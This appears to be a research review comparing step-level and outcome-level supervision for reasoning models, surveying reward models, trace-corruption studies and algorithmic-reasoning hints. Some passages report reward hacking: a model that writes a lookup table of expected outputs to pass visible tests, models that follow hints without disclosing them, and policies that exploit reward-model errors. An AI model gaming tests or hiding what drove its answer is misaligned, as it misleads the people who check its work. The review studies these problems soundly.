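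Jia and colleagues first tried these methods on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the guess, mostly without mentioning it. With the new methods, the model mentioned it much more often. To check whether more than the wording had changed, they altered the guess in either the question or the trace. After ordinary training, altering it in the question affected the answer more than altering it in the trace. After training with CoT Gradient, altering it in the trace had an effect about as large or larger. The model also solved more of the problems that came with wrong guesses, so in this experiment changing how the model reached its answer did reduce its reliance on a shortcut.

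The other two experiments were less encouraging for generalization. In one, a model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing visible tests. It learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. With CoT Gradient, this trick showed up in the trace far more often, but the model kept using it. With every method, the model passed only about 32% of the hidden tests.

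In the last experiment, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. With CoT Gradient, the model kept its ordinary accuracy, and the hint's value appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed the hint. Ordinary training made such traces less informative over time. Sending the answer through the trace made the hint's influence easier to see, but both models followed the wrong hints about equally often.

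## Does rewarding correct steps generalize better than rewarding correct answers?

In 2023, a model that scored every step of a solution picked correct answers to new exam questions more often than a model trained only on final answers. This is the best evidence that supervising steps helps on unfamiliar problems, but the model only chose among finished solutions. There is much less evidence that rewarding steps helps the model that writes the solutions generalize better, and DeepSeek trained two well-known reasoning models without step rewards.

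### From step labels to a score

A process reward model is usually a language model that predicts, after each step of a solution, whether the step is correct. Developers train it on solutions whose steps people have labeled. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known collection of such labels, PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions that an OpenAI model wrote to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics.

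In one problem, the solver must find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The usual method is to call the numerator x, write x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and get x = 14. Another is to write the fraction as 2k/5k, so that 5k = 6k − 7, k = 7 and the numerator is 14. Steps from either method could be labeled positive, because the rules required only that a step be correct, reasonable, easy to check and move toward the solution. Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favoring one path.

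The labels therefore record whether a step is valid, not whether a person would have taken it, though requiring steps to be easy to check may slightly favor human habits. Any benefit from these labels is evidence for training on sound reasoning, and only indirectly for training on human-like reasoning.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct.

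| Solution | Step scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| C | Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The average gives A and B almost the same score, even though one of B's steps is as likely to be wrong as right. The product separates them clearly, but it also penalizes C for being longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a more extreme case. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, 99 are correct on average, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%. A model rewarded for its number of correct steps can therefore learn to write solutions that are mostly correct but still fail.

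Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many generated solutions or to train the model that writes them. Uesato and colleagues did both. For training, they had the model propose 96 versions of each next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the model on the resulting solutions.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. The *outcome reward model* in the table learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer.

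| Training of the solver | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
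| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from process model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final answers were almost as good without any supervision of steps, but the reasoning was much worse. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days.

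The last two rows are more surprising, because the outcome reward model did about as well as the process reward model on reasoning too. Its predictions for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

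On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a different dataset from the one used in training, the models' error rates ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%, with no clear trend by type of supervision. The version ranked by the process reward model had the highest error rate, although a spread this small could be chance. Only wrong final answers counted as errors, so step supervision may still have improved the reasoning on the new problems.

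### Newer exams

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger base model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each held-out MATH problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, clearly beating both an outcome reward model and picking the most common answer. Its lead grew with the number of solutions it chose from.

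They then tested it on exams published after the base model's training data was collected. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
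| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The AMC is a mathematics competition, so it most resembles the training problems. There, the outcome reward model did much better than voting and was only 4 points behind the process reward model. On the three AP exams, the outcome model did worse than voting, while the process model did better than both. We would expect this pattern if the outcome model had learned cues that work for competition problems but fail elsewhere. But the samples are small: the largest gap, in calculus, is eight questions. Lightman and colleagues also call the shift modest.

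The two reward models also trained on different solutions. To remove this difference, the researchers used their large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step supervision still worked better at every amount of data. Part of its advantage over final-answer checking came from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which the answer check counts as correct. When the large model labeled whole solutions in place of the answer check, outcome supervision improved noticeably but remained worse than step supervision. Lightman and colleagues think step labels help because they show where a solution went wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking the whole solution wrong gives the model little information.

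Uesato and colleagues had found that rewarding steps and rewarding answers led to similar final-answer accuracy. "Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes that tie to the small number of step labels, which fits its own results. But its experiments didn't use the judge's scores to train the model that writes the solutions. The exam results show that step labels produce a better judge, and a solver trained with that judge could behave differently.

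### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. In the usual method, which Math-Shepherd introduced in 2023, a model finishes the solution many times from each step. These attempts are called rollouts, and the step's label is based on the share that reach the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains directly on this share, whereas a human label would be 0 or 1. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes later methods that organize the rollouts as a search tree.

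A rollout label measures how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. It therefore depends as much on the model that finishes the solution as on the step. If a solution contains an arithmetic slip, but the model notices it and recovers in seven of eight rollouts, the wrong step gets a label of 0.88. A correct first step on a very hard problem gets 0.13 if only one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer.

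This difference seems to matter more as problems get harder. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports results on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels had an F1 score of 62.5 on grade-school problems but 7.7 on the hardest olympiad-style ones. The same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels fell only from 68.2 to 44.3. The two training sets differ in other ways, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), earlier work found that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH.

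Step labels can also come from formal proof checkers. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Unlike rollout labels, these labels don't depend on whether some model could finish the proof.

Rollout labels also cause a problem when used as rewards. Suppose one step raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%, and another lowers it from 90% to 60%. A reward equal to the chance after the step gives the harmful step more (0.6 against 0.5). A reward equal to the change, called the *advantage*, gives +0.3 and −0.3. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so pointless steps don't raise the total. If the reward is the chance itself, each pointless step taken at a 90% chance adds another 0.9. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage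 of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while the chance of success can lead to worse results.

### Exploiting a step reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the most influential decision against process reward models. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for correct answers and for following the required format for its reasoning and answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because it found that the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

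*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes two more reasons DeepSeek gave for its failed early attempts. Outside neat mathematics, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

The finished R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, which came out after its training, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model trained without step rewards can generalize to a new exam of a familiar kind. But DeepSeek didn't successfully train a version with step rewards for comparison, so the result doesn't show that outcome rewards generalize better.

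The argument about exploitation applies to learned rewards in general, not only to those that score steps. When DeepSeek later used a learned model of human preferences for general tasks, it used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to exploitation. Step rewards are more vulnerable because judging a reasoning step usually takes a learned model, while a simple rule can often check a final answer.

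Even a simple rule for rewarding steps can go wrong. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K. They rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, and penalized it for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. If three of four steps match, the reward is 0.75. Adding two more matching steps raises it to 0.83 without triggering the penalty.

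| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Models trained this way often wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves. According to the paper's abstract, step-only training led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's results show the opposite. The validity figures cover only 45 questions, but they are a useful warning because Uesato and colleagues had found that step supervision makes reasoning sounder. The findings probably differ because human labelers reject a step that contradicts an earlier one, while the rule used here to reward steps checks only the numbers.

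The rule also gives no credit for a valid calculation that isn't in the reference solution, so it rewards imitating one written solution more than PRM800K's labels do. It raised accuracy by 10 points, but part of that gain may come from the extra information in the reference steps. When the two rewards were mixed, accuracy didn't rise steadily with the weight on steps. Equal weights gave 57.4%, and a reward that was 10% steps and 90% answer gave 49.3%, worse than rewarding the answer alone. Palandye and colleagues tested only on GSM8K, so we don't know how these models do on other problems.

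### What final answers can teach in principle

Researchers can use theory to estimate how many examples a learner needs when it is rewarded for correct steps and when it is rewarded for correct answers. Jia and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from imperfect algorithms, as long as the data cover the steps a new policy would take.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. The number of attempts it needs grows roughly as C·H³/ε², where H is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable error and C measures how varied the situations reached by different policies are. But they also construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, while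 about d²/ε² attempts are enough with a reward after each step. For d = 20, e^d is about 485 million and d² is 400, although the formulas leave out constants. The two results are compatible because the first is only useful when C is small.

Length creates a similar difficulty. Emadi models a chain in which good and bad early steps lead to increasingly similar later states, so the outcome carries less and less information about the early ones. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, outcomes can teach a learner only about steps within roughly

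ln(n·Δ²) / ln(1/η)

of the end, where n is the number of attempts and Δ² is the strength of the signal. With 10,000 attempts, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this is about 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts extend it only to 61, while raising η to 0.90 extends it to 72. Running many attempts from the same point helps little if their results are correlated, whereas a label partway through restarts the count. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because their coverage number grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

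*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that sees complete reasoning traces instead of verdicts on steps. A fixed but unknown rule writes the trace one token at a time, and the last token is the answer. If the learner sees every token, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the length of the trace, provided the set of possible rules isn't too rich (it has finite VC dimension). If the learner sees only the answer, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, so how much traces reduce the number of examples needed, if at all, depends on the set of rules.

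All of this concerns how much data a learner needs, and none of it promises that a rule learned on one kind of problem will work on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, address that question directly. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward in training and is easier to learn than real reasoning. Training on outcomes then favors the shortcut. On new data, the model's error is at least

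(1 − η)·δ

where η now stands for the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and δ for the least error it makes on the others. More training examples of the same types leave this bound unchanged. Rewarding steps removes the problem, they argue, because a shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps.

Their theorem assumes that last claim, and its conclusion depends mostly on it. The claim holds when the model has to work through the steps to get the answer. But a model can write a valid derivation and take its answer from somewhere else, like the one that correctly worked out a perimeter of 30 and then copied 32 from a hint. Such a model would earn nearly perfect step rewards and still use the shortcut. Models can also learn well from corrupted traces, which is hard to explain if valid steps are what prevent shortcuts.

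### Outcome rewards that produce step judgments

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to judge steps without being trained on step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model specifically to do this. The model labels each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the whole solution is correct, but only the prediction earns a reward. If the conditions of the information bound described earlier hold, this reward should also improve the step labels.

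The method used only 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, with problems getting harder from left to right. The models in all four rows start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| Rollout step labels | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Outcome labels, no written check | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
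| Outcome rewards, written check | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 |

Training on rollout labels made the model better on the easiest problems but worse than no training on the hardest, as a shortcut would. Outcome rewards helped at every difficulty level. However, the models in the two middle rows give scores without writing anything first, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label source from the benefit of thinking in text. The third row suggests that the written check matters a lot, since that model had about 60 times as many outcome labels as the one in the last row.

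A version that started from a model already trained to reason did better still, averaging 85.2, up from 60.3 before this training. These models could find many mistakes when asked even before it, so outcome rewards seem to have improved an existing ability. Some of that ability may come from human-written corrections in earlier training data.

The gains were smaller for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many turns. The reasoning model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%, and a larger model got slightly worse on one of the four task sets. The theory predicts smaller gains when the outcome depends less on whether each step is correct, and an agent can often recover from a bad step or fail despite good ones.

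### Grading whole proofs

Final-answer rewards can't train a model to prove theorems, because a proof has no number at the end to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Their alternative is a learned grader. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and a model learned to write a list of problems and then a score. Its reward for the score was

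1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Under this reward, a grader that gives a proof the same score as the expert, say 0.5, gets the full reward even if it based that score on a mistake that isn't in the proof. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check whether the problems the first grader lists are real and justify its score, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the first grader's reports, as judged by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

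The model that writes the proofs also has to grade them. The proof counts for 76% of its reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and nothing if the model presents it as correct. As the proofs improved, the researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and labeled the proof according to the problems that the second grader confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this labeling replaced human scoring entirely.

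Using a large amount of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs, so the model hadn't only learned to satisfy its own grader. The contest problems were new but similar in kind to the training problems, which also came largely from olympiads. Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model with a reward for each step, so their results don't show which kind of feedback generalizes better.

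Their approach falls between outcome and process supervision. The grader reads the reasoning but gives the whole proof a single score, and any valid argument can earn full marks, even one a person would not have thought of. A formal checker such as Lean almost completely removes the distinction between outcome and process supervision, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Rewarding the outcome then also rewards correct steps, and there is no learned judge to exploit.

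AI companies' internal models proved several major theorems in 2026, but this provides little evidence about which kind of reward works better. The companies have published the proofs, in several cases with versions that a computer can check. However, no public account of the training seems detailed enough to show how much step rewards, learned graders, formal checkers or rewards for correct final answers contributed to the models' success.

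## Do the steps a model learns from have to be valid?

The steps don't always have to be valid. Small models trained to solve mazes with search records from other mazes mostly did as well as models trained on the right records. But when researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with steps from other problems, the models did slightly worse than models trained without any steps, and on longer problems they did little better than always guessing the same answer. Programs wrote the steps in both experiments, which helps separate the effect of valid steps from that of human-like ones.

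### Search records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained language models to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a reasoning trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each step, A* takes the cell on the open list with the lowest value of

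f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell five moves from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, has f = 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records every cell that A* adds to either list, with its coordinates, g and h. A program can therefore replay a model's trace and find the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

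The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so no earlier training could have taught them about mazes. For the corrupted version, the researchers shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes but left the mazes and paths unchanged. This is a random-signal control because a swapped trace has the right format but describes a search through a different maze.

One training set used mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the other used grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each model found a legal path to the goal in 1,000 test mazes of each type.

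| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

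(The Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops. The caves have open chambers and looping corridors.)

Training on traces helped a great deal, but the traces didn't have to match the maze. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes wrote only invalid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize that these models did better on some unfamiliar mazes than models trained on matching traces.

For the models trained on random walls, swapping the traces improved performance in general but did not make the model more robust to a change from random walls. It added 33 points on caves, but also 33 points on the familiar random walls. On Wilson mazes, the model with swapped traces scored 43 points lower than on random walls, while the model with correct traces scored 15 points lower. The clearest case of better generalization comes from the models trained on Wilson mazes. The one with swapped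 traces scored 11.7% on caves, and the one with correct traces solved none.

The advantage on random walls remained when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, though it fell to about 22 points. Reinforcement learning after this training also raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces from random-wall mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

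In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when some of the correct traces were replaced with swapped ones, then recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. That would explain the drop, because a model trained on a mixture can't predict whether its next trace will be reliable.

### Arithmetic with steps a program can check

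In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant.

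All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference solution has five steps:

- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16
- organs per marsh: z = A · m = 336, which becomes 14

The generator records which other quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check that a step uses the right inputs, that earlier steps defined them and that the arithmetic is correct. If a model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w, the step fails the check even though A and Q are both 21, because the number of manatees is unrelated to how many organs each manatee has.

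Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that need 20 to 23. They trained some models on traces swapped between problems. For others, they shuffled together all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest readable. The 10% version scrambles a tenth of the sentences, rounded to whole sentences, or an average of 21% of the tokens. The 30% version scrambles an average of 29% of the tokens.

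| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 82% for swapped traces looks impressive until one compares it with the last row. Models that wrote only the answer did better. Most of the problems in the first column are short, and a model can solve those without writing anything down. On the longer problems, the swapped model scored about 17%, while always answering 0 would score about 15%. (Zero is a common answer because multiplying by zero anywhere in the chain gives zero.)

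Light scrambling did not hurt performance. The 2-point advantage at 23 operations is too small to be meaningful, because two training runs on correct traces differed by ten points there. None of the scrambled traces passes the checker, so invalid traces worked as well as valid ones here. But the scrambled block keeps all the names and numbers, and the first step of any solution has to be a quantity that the problem states, like the 18 ilea. Scrambling it may remove very little that the model can't read in the question. With 30% scrambled, the model scored 40 points lower at 20 operations, though it still did far better than a model without traces.

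A trace can break the formal rules and still contain most of the useful intermediate results. Losing those results is what hurts performance, at least when the problem is too long to solve without them.

### Valid training and invalid output

Training a model only on valid traces doesn't guarantee that it will produce valid ones on harder problems. Among the right answers from the model trained on valid traces, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% for problems with 15 operations, 7.5% for 20 and 31.6% for 23. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no grammatical or arithmetic errors, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

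Right answers with invalid traces are a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its traces, but they are weaker evidence that the steps don't matter. Of the 377 traces with a right answer that failed because a step used the wrong inputs, 234 still got the value that the right inputs would have given, and 119 later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values. In the published counts for problems with 23 operations, the model was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% when it wasn't. That is a strong association, although hard problems could cause both invalid traces and wrong answers.

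Puduppully and colleagues also found that a model trained on valid steps can learn a shortcut. Every training question in iGSM asks about the last quantity in a chain, so a model can compute toward the end of the chain without considering the question. This could explain why models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues kept the problem but asked about a different quantity, unnecessary steps appeared in 3.7% of correctly answered problems, up from 0.4%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led toward the quantity in the original question.

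The tendency is mild, since most traces still contained no unnecessary steps. But the model had trained only on perfect solutions, and these didn't fully determine the rule it learned for choosing steps.

### Why swapped traces worked in one task

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies test different kinds of shift. The new mazes have different layouts but the same size, while the harder arithmetic problems need a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last. A network can do only a limited number of such calculations before it has to write something down, so the content of the trace should matter more as the chain grows.

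The maze study tested performance on longer searches, but only for a model trained on correct traces. That model, trained on A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, solved 67.8% of new mazes with traces in that range, 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. Testing a swapped model on the same mazes would show whether it keeps its advantage on longer searches.

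The kind of shift can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagree in-distribution. Swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar Wilson mazes by 73 points over no traces, but lowered it by 6 points on familiar arithmetic problems. Extra computation might account for this difference, since each token a model writes gives it another chance to compute, whatever the token is. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens replaced written steps with little loss on a task whose parts can be worked out in parallel. Filler doesn't seem to help in the same way when each step needs the result of the previous one. Parts of a maze can be examined in parallel, for instance by ruling out many dead ends at once, and a maze trace gives the model thousands of tokens in which to compute.

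Another possibility is that a swapped trace may still teach the model how the grid works, because it lists neighboring cells on the same kind of grid, as a path does. Training on blank tokens of the same length, as Zhu and colleagues did with language tasks, could separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

The error counts suggest why swapped traces beat correct ones. Across the five types of maze, the model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls wrote malformed text in 31% of its traces, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that models often kept writing until they reached the length limit without producing a valid path. A correct trace requires accurate bookkeeping over thousands of tokens, and one mistake can throw off the rest. A model has far fewer chances to make such a mistake if it only has to write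 a plausible search of some other maze.

If so, a more capable model should benefit from correct traces, and in one experiment it mostly did. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a lot of text, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written as sentences.

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
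| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, but the pattern looks more like the one in arithmetic. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every type of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on all but one type. Compared with no traces, correct traces raised the score by 21 points on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, but lowered it by 8 on caves, so valid steps didn't help with every change of layout. Qwen may also have been trained on maze problems earlier, which would explain why it needed no traces for the familiar ones.

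### Supervising an algorithm's own states

*Neural algorithmic reasoning* is a field that trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms such as sorting or finding shortest paths. Its main benchmark, CLRS, supplies *hints*, which are the algorithm's exact state after each step. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the items and the two that the algorithm will compare next. The usual loss is

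L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

where the sum runs over the steps t. Researchers normally train on inputs with up to 16 items and test on 64. Since the steps are valid by construction, this is a favorable setting for process supervision. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) gives the standard rationale, which is protection from shortcuts.

Results have been mixed for years. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compared models trained with and without hints on 18 algorithms. Plain hint supervision had a higher average score on 6 and a lower one on 12, though many differences were small. The table gives F1 scores for some of the larger differences, measured on inputs four times the largest training size.

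| Algorithm | No hints | Hints | Hints used for invariance | Improved model, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Articulation points | 82.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that an algorithm's steps can be a poor fit for a network. Insertion sort, for example, moves one item at a time, while a network can update all the items at once. Their model trained without hints settled almost all of its sorting output in the first few steps. They improved this model, mainly by letting it pass its own unsupervised intermediate results from step to step, and the improved version beat plain hint supervision on 14 of the 18 algorithms.

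The fourth column shows that the hints do contain useful information. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023) uses them to find changes to the input that shouldn't affect a step. For example, bubble sort compares two items at a time, so changing any other item doesn't affect that comparison. The method trains the network to represent the original and changed inputs similarly. This worked better than training the network to copy the steps, and it beat the improved model without hints on 14 of the 17 algorithms with results for both.

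Supervising valid steps also doesn't ensure that a network follows them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the official CLRS model on insertion sort and found that the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly moved. They then decoded the network's hidden representations as if each step were the last. After four steps, half of the 64 test sequences were already in order, although insertion sort itself needed at least 14 steps for every one of them. The network was reaching the answer by another route. (They followed training for only 1,000 updates, so longer training might have reduced the hint loss further.)

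Their own design makes the hints harder to ignore. After every step, the network has to convert its hidden representation of each item into one of a few discrete roles, such as "the item being inserted", and only the roles and the items' values pass to the next step. After training on sequences of 16 items, it sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 correctly. Without extra supervision of the part of the state that tracks the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even on sequences of 16. But the design already contains much of insertion sort, including the order in which items can interact, so the perfect score isn't due to supervision alone. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) also combines supervised states with discrete representations, in a transformer that generalizes to larger problems.

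Even a network that reproduces every hint can fail later. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) studied breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a starting point one connection at a time. The hint is the set of points reached so far. They trained 23 copies of a small network on graphs with at most 16 points, and all stayed exact on sparse mazes up to 403 steps deep. This is impressive generalization from supervised steps, although the study has no version without hints for comparison.

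On graphs that were both deep and densely connected, 6 of the 23 copies suddenly marked points as reached long before the search got to them. All six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. The network also received each point's number of neighbors, which breadth-first search doesn't need. Every point in the dense test graphs had at least 15 neighbors, but only one of the 61,200 points in training had that many. Setting this input to a typical value removed the failures, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. The correct steps had not determined what the network would do in situations that training hardly covered. The coverage condition in Jia and colleagues' theorem describes the same gap.

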